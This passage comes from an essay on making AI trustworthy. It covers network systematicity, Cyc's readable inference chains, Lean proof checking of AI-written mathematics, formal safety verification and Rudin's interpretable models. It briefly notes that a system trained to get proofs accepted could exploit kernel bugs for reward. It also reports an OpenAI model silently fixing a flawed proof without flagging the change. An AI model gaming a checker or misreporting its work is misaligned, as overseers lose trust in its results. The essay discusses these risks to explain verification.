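No single number in the sum represents John alone. To find the lover, one multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the lover list and adds the products. This gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is John's list. The method recovers John exactly because the two role lists are at right angles and have length 1. The same four units can represent "The girl loves John" with a different grid of numbers.

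Fodor and McLaughlin (1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, answered that the representation of John can be recovered from the grid but is not present in it, so it cannot cause what the network does next. They also pointed out that a network need not use Smolensky's scheme.

Experiments can test whether trained networks become systematic. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but used other verbs in thousands of longer commands. When tested on commands that combined "jump" with words like "twice", the best network got about 1 per cent right. Five years later, in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, so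 that it practised combining new words. It then did about as well as human volunteers on further invented languages, and made almost no mistakes on the "jump" commands. It still failed completely when a command needed a longer sequence of actions than any in its training.

Networks may not need special practice to recombine the parts of a task. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, found that ordinary networks learned to do this once they had enough data and enough units, provided the training examples covered the possible combinations well. When a network succeeded, a simple linear readout of its internal activity could identify the parts, much as in Smolensky's scheme. In 2026 OpenAI's models wrote long formal proofs. A checking program rejects such a proof unless every symbol keeps its meaning and every step fits the others. These proofs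 are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks cannot handle parts and roles, although they are not a controlled test, because the models can discard failed attempts and try again.

A weaker form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise still holds. Networks can be systematic, but their design does not guarantee it, and a network may recombine words well in one range of cases and fail just outside it. Someone who wants to rely on the network has to test it to find out where that range ends.

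### What Lenat and Marcus ask for

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make the case for inspection. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a four-decade project to write down common sense in a form that computers can reason with, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of large language models. They list 16 abilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where errors are costly. These fall into six groups:

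- Accounting for answers: explaining a line of reasoning down to its sources, and knowing what it does and does not know.
- Inference: deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation.
- Expressive language: handling words like "every" and "some", and phrases like "believes that" and "hopes that".
- Revisable and local truths: withdrawing conclusions when new information arrives, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of the context in which a statement holds.
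- Dealing with people: modelling what a listener knows, following ethical principles that anyone affected can read, and using language and senses as far as the job requires.
- Resources: broad knowledge and sufficient speed.

The need for an expressive language rules out the simplest databases. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A system that cannot represent this difference will draw false conclusions from at least one of them.

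Only some of the abilities on this list help people check a system's reasoning. Analogy, for instance, makes a system more capable but doesn't give people a new way to catch its mistakes. Lenat and Marcus exempt narrow tools such as calculators, which lack nearly all 16 abilities, on the grounds that people understand when to trust them. A neural network that reads mammograms is also a narrow tool, but people know much less about when it fails.

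Their examples of failure come from 2023 and are weak evidence about current systems. In one, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Their complaint about sources remains more relevant. A physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference got a convincing citation to an article that did not exist. Language models now often write out their reasoning, but this does not show that the written steps produced the answer.

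### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Cyc combines a knowledge base with an inference engine, which derives consequences from the statements in it. Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of those statements by hand, most of them general rules of thumb. They found the rules by studying ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had taken for granted. If a sentence says that a horse went into a barn while "its head" was wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalise this as far as it held, perhaps to "animals have heads", and file it under the contexts where it applied.

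Lenat and Marcus illustrate the engine with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The programmer enters the situation as a logical formula, with a clause ruling out any earlier walk by the daughter. The engine then assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus give six common-sense premises and the opening moves, and the whole chain goes something like this:

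1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so people love their daughters.
2. The person watching therefore loves this daughter.
3. Somebody who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
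6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

Anyone who asks why the conclusion was reached gets this chain, with the source of every premise. A reader who doubts the conclusion can say which premise she rejects. She might object, for example, that the parent may be too worried about a fall to smile.

Nearly all of Cyc's premises are true only by default, so its reasoning produces arguments rather than proofs. Cyc therefore gathers arguments for and against a conclusion and applies further rules to choose between them, giving priority to specific arguments over general ones.

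The engine also has to be fast. General-purpose reasoning in a language as rich as Cyc's is extremely slow, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every step. Cyc used to fall back on a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat's team switched it off about ten years before the paper, after he noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out on it. Cyc's failure to find an argument for a conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that no argument exists.

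### What a readable chain can hide

An example from Lenat and Marcus shows how a documented premise can mislead. They suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but that most residents of Vitoria, a city in the Basque Country, speak Basque. If Fred lives in Vitoria, Cyc applies the more specific rule and concludes that he speaks Basque. In fact, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so given that premise, Cyc would override a good general rule with a bad specific one and accurately record each step. The record might reassure a reader who doesn't know the city, though one who does would see the mistake at once.

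Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to error. Of the six premises about the first step, only the premise that a daughter is a child has no exceptions. If each of the other five held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 77 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. A hundred independent premises that were each 99 per cent reliable would all hold only 37 per cent of the time. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, and Cyc does weigh competing arguments, but a reader who finds every step plausible can easily be too confident in the whole argument.

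The knowledge base is too big for anyone to read in full. Cyc has more than ten million statements, and reading ten million at ten seconds each would take about 28,000 hours, or fourteen working years. Supporters can reply that checking one answer requires reading only the premises the engine used, which are all in the chain. This is a real advantage over a network. But the chain doesn't show whether an exception is missing, such as a drug interaction that nobody entered. Cyc has a tool that warns staff when a new statement appears to contradict an old one, but it doesn't detect missing statements.

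Writing the knowledge down also takes a lot of work. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc took about 2,000 person-years, and experiments with larger teams mostly reduced total productivity. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. Some knowledge may never fit the format, and they also grant that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like. A radiologist's sense of what a suspicious shadow looks like is much the same kind of knowledge, which is why hospitals turned to networks for images.

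### What is known about Cyc's performance

There is little public evidence of how well Cyc works, given its age and size. Lenat and Marcus describe what it can do but give no accuracy figures, error rates or results on a shared benchmark. Their most interesting application is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group in Ohio. Statistical methods had found many noisy correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, and Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. Some chains implied further facts, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in the patient database. This is a good use of explicit reasoning because checking those facts can show that a chain is wrong. However, they do not report how many chains held up when tested.

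Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, are sympathetic to Cyc but find it hard to judge because it is proprietary. They describe its reception outside Cycorp, the company that owns it, as lukewarm. They also worry about how much computing power its many reasoners need, and that its human-written rules may contain unnoticed biases.

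Their alternative is s(CASP), an open-source reasoner with far fewer mechanisms. It starts from a question, works backwards through the rules and keeps the successful derivation as its justification. Developers have used it to advise physicians on managing chronic heart failure, among other things. Tudor and colleagues compare it with Lenat and Marcus's list of abilities, mostly by giving an example of each. The examples show that s(CASP) can do these things, but not how reliably it does them at scale. Cyc's answers can be inspected, but without an independent test on problems its staff had not seen, we cannot say how often they are right.

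### Letting a network propose and a program check

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models and did not expect it to replace them. In this kind of hybrid, often called a neurosymbolic system, a network supplies breadth and fluency while a symbolic reasoner supplies inference and explanation. As a trial, the Cyc team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object.

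Tudor and colleagues describe chatbots that already divide the work this way, with a language model translating a user's words into logical statements for s(CASP). The translation is the weak point. If a patient writes that she has stopped taking her tablets but the model records that she still takes them, the advice can hurt her even if every later step is valid and documented.

In another arrangement, the network may propose anything and a separate program decides whether to accept it, so users do not have to rely on the network being right. This works well when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anybody can check the answer 89 and 97 by multiplying them, regardless of who or what suggested it.

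Mathematical proof has the same feature when somebody writes it in a sufficiently strict language. Lean is one such language, and also the program that checks what people write in it. A very small theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b = b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which just applies a theorem from Lean's library. As *AIProver* (2026) explains, Lean represents theorems as types and proofs as terms of those types. Checking a proof is therefore a larger version of how many programming languages check that a function meant to return a number does so.

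The component that checks the proof is called the kernel. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that only the kernel needs to be trusted, because it rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the size of Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, which is small enough to audit. The same protection applies when a neural network writes the proof. If the network cites a theorem that does not exist or skips a difficult case, the kernel rejects the proof.

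The kernel can also contain mistakes. On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug affected only proofs that ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already existed. Six days later the Lean developers fixed a second bug, which affected even the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker called nanoda did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the Lean bug, showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda.

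An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. A system trained to get proofs accepted is a greater worry, because exploiting a bug would earn it the same reward as proving a theorem. Several people have written their own kernels, and Lean hosts a site for comparing them, since disagreements can reveal errors that neither kernel would catch alone. People still have to trust a small part of the system.

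### Why somebody still has to read the statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 because its natural numbers have no negatives and subtraction on them stops at zero by design. Someone who forgot this could state a theorem that was meant to describe debts but doesn't. A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them.

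When mathematics is formalised, people therefore still have to check that the formal statements match the originals. *AIProver* separates the properties that Lean certifies, such as the absence of gaps in the proof, from semantic correctness, which means that the formal theorem has the same content as the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions. A separate judge has to check semantic correctness. For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the authors used an AI assistant to write the Lean code but reviewed the statements themselves.

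Checking only the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. The source release for *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) contains 1,945,081 lines of Lean, too many for anyone to sensibly read. Its authors take responsibility for the definitions, the target theorem and the match between the formal and ordinary mathematics, and leave the proof steps to Lean's kernel. But one line of the statement can rest on many definitions, which the reader also has to follow. In a new field, deciding whether the definitions are right may take nearly as much expertise as the proof.

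A proof written in ordinary language beside the Lean code can still be wrong after the statement has been checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a deliberately bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the factorisation equals −1, so the proof is wrong although the theorem is true. When a user asked an OpenAI model to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without flagging the change and produced a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted the valid proof, but the written one was still wrong.

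Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and published a long paper with a Lean formalisation. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the nearest Lean version requires five. A second estimate has a different bound and argument in Lean than in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the final theorem. But they argue that the code does not verify the paper's intermediate steps, which other mathematicians might want to reuse. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two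 distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating ordinary mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so people may still be able to translate a particular paper well. But it does mean that no single program can take over translation, the last job left to people, for every text.

A proof can be verified without people understanding it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Kirsh measures explicitness by how much work a given reader must do, so such a proof is highly explicit for the kernel that checks it but barely explicit for a mathematician. It may still be opaque in Humphreys' sense, even though every step is written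 down.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, so the release gives a rare chance to compare checked and unchecked AI reasoning. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a much smaller set of results, each with a Lean certificate.

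Mistakes appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. A proof checker's kernel catches sign errors that a tired referee can miss. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His main worry was the majority that had no Lean verification.

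Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it had attempted. The number of failures matters a good deal when a proof has not been formalised, because the model selected its successes from thousands of attempts and readers need to know how often it wrongly reports success. It hardly matters for a formalised theorem, since the kernel has checked the proof.

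Asking another language model to check a result is a poor substitute for using a kernel, a proof-checking program small enough to audit. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) showed one of the best-known results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it a serious hallucination. That verdict may be right or wrong, and the reader has no kernel to settle the question.

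OpenAI could not have formalised everything quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. Each formalisation adds to the library that later proofs can use, so the work required may fall. For now, checked and unchecked results sit in the same repository, and somebody who reads only the headline number will trust them equally.

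### Whether the method works outside mathematics

In mathematics, axioms fully define what a theorem is about. Outside mathematics, someone has to connect the symbols to the world. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis* describes a design that does this with a machine-learning model, which scores how well items match the parts of a patent claim. Lean then certifies what follows from those scores. If the model gives a high score to a bad match, the certificate will still be valid, but the legal conclusion may be wrong.

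*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

If a neural network set the dose on an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below 4 millimoles per litre. Nobody would need to know how the network chose a dose, because the pump would deliver it only if the verifier could prove that blood sugar in the model would not fall below that limit.

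The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. A patient who has caught a virus or kinked the tube may respond in ways the equations leave out, so a dose proven safe can still be dangerous. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this problem rules out such guarantees against the largest risks, because nobody has detailed enough models of human bodies or societies, or good enough measurements to feed into them.

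Defenders of the proposal can answer that the model does not have to be exact. It can give a range for each patient's sensitivity to insulin, and the verifier can require a dose to be safe across the whole range. A monitor can also compare the patient's measured blood sugar with the model's predictions and switch to a simple fallback when they diverge. These measures are sensible, and engineers already use similar ones. But a wider range makes dosing more cautious, and a wide enough range would stop the pump from giving any insulin, which would also harm the patient. The model's designers also cannot specify a range for a cause they have not thought of.

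The method works best when both the environment and the goal are narrow. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network will not advise that there is no conflict. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, which flight testing could not do, but it does not account for a faulty sensor that reports the other aircraft in the wrong place.

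For the mammogram network, writing the specification is the harder part. A verifier might prove that a slight change in brightness never moves a particular image's score across the threshold. But to prove that the network finds cancers, someone would first have to define which patterns of pixels show cancer, and a hospital with that definition would have little need for the network.

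## The case for models that are interpretable by design

A hospital that wants a readable system can let a program learn from data but restrict what it may produce, for instance to a short list of rules or a table of points. Nobody then has to write down the knowledge by hand, as Cyc's staff did. The best-known advocate of this approach is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), she criticises using a model nobody can follow and then building another model to explain it. The second model would make the original unnecessary if the two always agreed, and if they sometimes disagree, some of its explanations are wrong.

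Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for any person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. The right restriction depends on the field. For tables of data, it often means using only a few variables.

Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, that interpretable models are easier to debug, and that the law should bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. These claims need separate evidence, because someone could agree that interpretable models are easier to debug and still think they are usually less accurate.

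### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It requires more than 130 answers about the defendant, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a much simpler model could do as well. Rudin was one of the colleagues. Their program, CORELS, learns short lists of rules such as this one, in which "priors" are earlier offences:

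```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male               → arrest
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3       → arrest
else if priors are more than 3                → arrest
else                                          → no arrest
```

To use the list, one reads from the top and stops at the first line that fits.

The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The program had to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other nine. Its rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Since 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge, predicting no new charge for everyone would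 have been right 54 per cent of the time, so neither method predicts very well.

This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks because COMPAS is not one. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from data on other defendants in the same county. The comparison with random forests matters more for the trade-off. The rule lists were about as accurate as these models, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complicated to follow.

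CORELS scores each list by adding a penalty for every rule to the share of training cases the list gets wrong. In the main experiments the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people. There are too many possible lists to try them all. But the first rule that fits a case decides it, so later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If a list's opening rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far, CORELS can discard every list that begins with them. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list built from the same conditions scores better. FOIL, which adds one condition at a time, gives no such guarantee.

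A defence lawyer could object to much in these three rules. They predict arrest for a 22-year-old with two priors but not for a 24-year-old with the same record, and for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. They also leave out how serious the current charge is. Rudin reports that COMPAS leaves this out too, but she suspects that many judges don't know it.

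Readable models also make clerical mistakes easier to catch, because a defendant who knows the formula can redo the sum. Rudin describes typing errors in COMPAS forms that may have decided whether people got bail or parole. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such errors, and Angelino and colleagues mention that courts have miscalculated a fully public score with only nine factors.

### The credit-scoring competition

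In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO gave researchers data on people's credit histories and whether they had defaulted on a loan. It asked for a model of default risk and an explanation of its predictions. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recall in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the organisers of this challenge did not expect an accurate model to be interpretable in itself.

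Rudin's group entered an interpretable model anyway, a two-layer additive risk model described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It sorts the 23 variables into groups, such as one for missed payments. A small model turns each group into a subscore, and another small model combines the subscores into an overall risk estimate. A loan officer can therefore see which part of an applicant's history raised the estimate, and by how much.

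Rudin and colleagues compared it with other methods on ten test sets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables) | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 |
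| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model scored highest, but its lead of about one point over the best black box is smaller than the spread of about two points between test sets. The result is therefore good evidence that interpretability did not reduce accuracy here, but poor evidence that it helped. Even simpler models were accurate enough. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.6 per cent accuracy for a version with a single layer, and a decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72 per cent.

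In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, replied that his scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this result was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that such results are the norm for data like Hoadley's, and that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. A linear model, for example, has to change its predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each variable, can let the predicted risk fall through early adulthood and then level off, and a person can still read the curve.

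The models in the table reach similar accuracy by relying on different variables. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled a variable called ExternalRiskEstimate, the error measure of the boosted trees rose by 18 per cent and that of the two-layer model by only 1 per cent. Logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit that people were using, which had little effect on the two-layer model. A loan officer who reads one accurate model can therefore learn how that model scores an applicant, but not why people default. One model might also reject an applicant whom another, equally accurate model would accept.

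ExternalRiskEstimate, as its name suggests, is a risk score that someone else calculated. A model that uses it can be fully readable and still depend partly on a number whose origin the loan officer can't examine.

### Why a simple model is likely to exist

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a definition. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average error of model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the smallest error. For a chosen margin θ:

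```
Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }
```

If the best model gets 27 per cent of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that gets at most 28 per cent wrong.

Suppose that every complex model has a simple model whose outputs differ from its own by no more than some small distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything within δ of it, the set also contains that simple model, which is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model. A larger set can hold more of these regions without overlap, and each separate region contains a different simple model.

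This makes an accurate simple model likely but not certain, because a large set could still contain no model whose neighbours are all good. The argument also holds only if simple neighbours exist. Rudin and colleagues think they usually do for tables of data, where a shallow decision tree can come close to a deeper one if the deeper one has not merely memorised its training cases.

Measuring a Rashomon set is hard, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. The FICO results fit this pattern.

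Rudin and colleagues attribute many large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. If two people have identical credit records and only one defaults, every model will be wrong about one of them. When there are many such cases, a complex model tends to fit accidents in the training data and do badly on new data. The modeller notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform nearly as well as the best one.

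A black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs lack the noise found in real outcomes. A simple copy of it will therefore usually be less accurate than the original, even where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would do equally well. People who have seen only poor copies may wrongly conclude that simple models are always less accurate.

Programs can now list the entire Rashomon set for small decision trees. One found the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, and an interactive display lets people browse them. A criminologist who sees a rule that makes no sense can look for an equally accurate tree without it.

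### The asthma rule

The most famous example of debugging a readable model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a neural network that was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, according to a course presentation by Verma and Gill (2021).

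*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that another program, learning rules from the same data, found that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and that hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, because doctors considered them high-risk. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

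The network had probably learned the same thing, but its test results could not reveal this because the patients in the test data had received the same special treatment. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma. According to Verma and Gill's figures, that choice lowered AUC by 0.09, so this well-known argument for readable models comes from a case in which the readable model performed substantially worse.

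In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) accept that accuracy and intelligibility often conflict. They propose an additive model that also includes selected pairs of variables, each of which a doctor can view as a plot. According to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, such models are often as accurate as models with no limit on complexity.

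The newer model exposed more false lessons from the pneumonia data. According to Caruana (2022), it also assigned a lower risk to patients with heart disease, chest pain or an obstructed airway. He considers the model correct for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths, since the forecast doesn't change anyone's treatment, but a hospital would have to repair the model before using it.

Doctors have to estimate the right weight for asthma when repairing the model, because the data cannot show how patients with asthma would fare without special treatment, and researchers can't ethically withhold that treatment to find out. Correcting this weight alone may not be enough, because an obstructed airway also lowers the predicted risk, and many patients with one may also have asthma.

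A tester could find this fault without a readable model by giving the network the same patient record twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the results. But she would first have to suspect asthma, and the readable rule raised that suspicion. A hospital could also train a readable model just to look for problems and then use a corrected network, but Caruana answers that the network may have learned other bad patterns that the readable model missed.

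Rudin's experience with debugging comes from New York, where she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions from electrical records, some dating from the 1880s. No algorithm beat another by more than about one per cent. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression model, so they could point out mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did, though Rudin does not say by how much.

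### Prototypes and concepts for images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data whose columns mean something to people. Rudin accepts that very complex networks are best for images and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in such data, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

Mammograms don't fit that explanation very well, because an image does not fully determine whether a woman will receive a cancer diagnosis. The greater difficulty, which formal verification also faces, is that nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show cancer, so no known list of simple rules performs nearly as well as a good network. The Rashomon argument therefore fails, however noisy the diagnoses are, because it assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it.

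Researchers have built networks with a stage near the end that people can interpret. A prototype network for identifying birds, for example, stores parts of its training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow. Given a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each stored part, multiplies the similarities by weights, and adds them up to predict the species. A user can see which parts matched and how much each match contributed to the prediction.

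Rudin reported in 2018 that these networks were as accurate as the black boxes they modified. The fuller paper, *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), reports a loss in accuracy of up to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the underlying network. The readable stage also relies on similarities that ordinary opaque layers calculate, so a user may assume that two patches matched because of the shape of a beak when the network was responding to colour.

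A concept bottleneck model bases its prediction on named features. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict features such as wing colour, and then to predict a bird's species from those features alone. A network for mammograms might use features such as ragged edges and clusters of calcium specks. A radiologist who disagreed with the network about a ragged edge could correct that feature and see how the final score changed.

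The effect on accuracy varied with the task. The bottleneck networks misclassified roughly 20 to 24 per cent of bird pictures, compared with about 17 per cent for an ordinary network, but they graded arthritis from knee X-rays at least as well as an ordinary network. Somebody also has to label the features in the training images, and the network can't use a sign of disease that is missing from the list. If the features are scores rather than yes-or-no answers, a score for "ragged edge" can also carry other information that helps the final prediction, so it may not mean what its label suggests.

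### Language models with few connections

A fixed list of concepts is even less practical for language, since a text can be about anything. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between units instead. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit had few connections and a person could hope to trace them.

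Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network equally good at predicting code. The one for quotation marks needed only nine connections. It detects the opening mark, registers which kind it is, and copies that information to the end of the text.

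Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they understood a circuit is that they predicted its mistakes. One model judged how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did start closing long lists wrongly. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

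Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked ones that looked simple. In harder tasks, single concepts were often still spread over several units.

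*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It covers OpenAI's coding model and a pair of models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary, with another ordinary language model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. This is progress towards networks that people can read piece by piece, but someone could understand many single weights without knowing what they do together.

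### Barring opaque models

Rudin's proposed law would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling a black box in such cases would count as false advertising. Because companies earn less from a formula that anyone can copy, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She admits that a law that is too broad could discourage companies from building useful systems.

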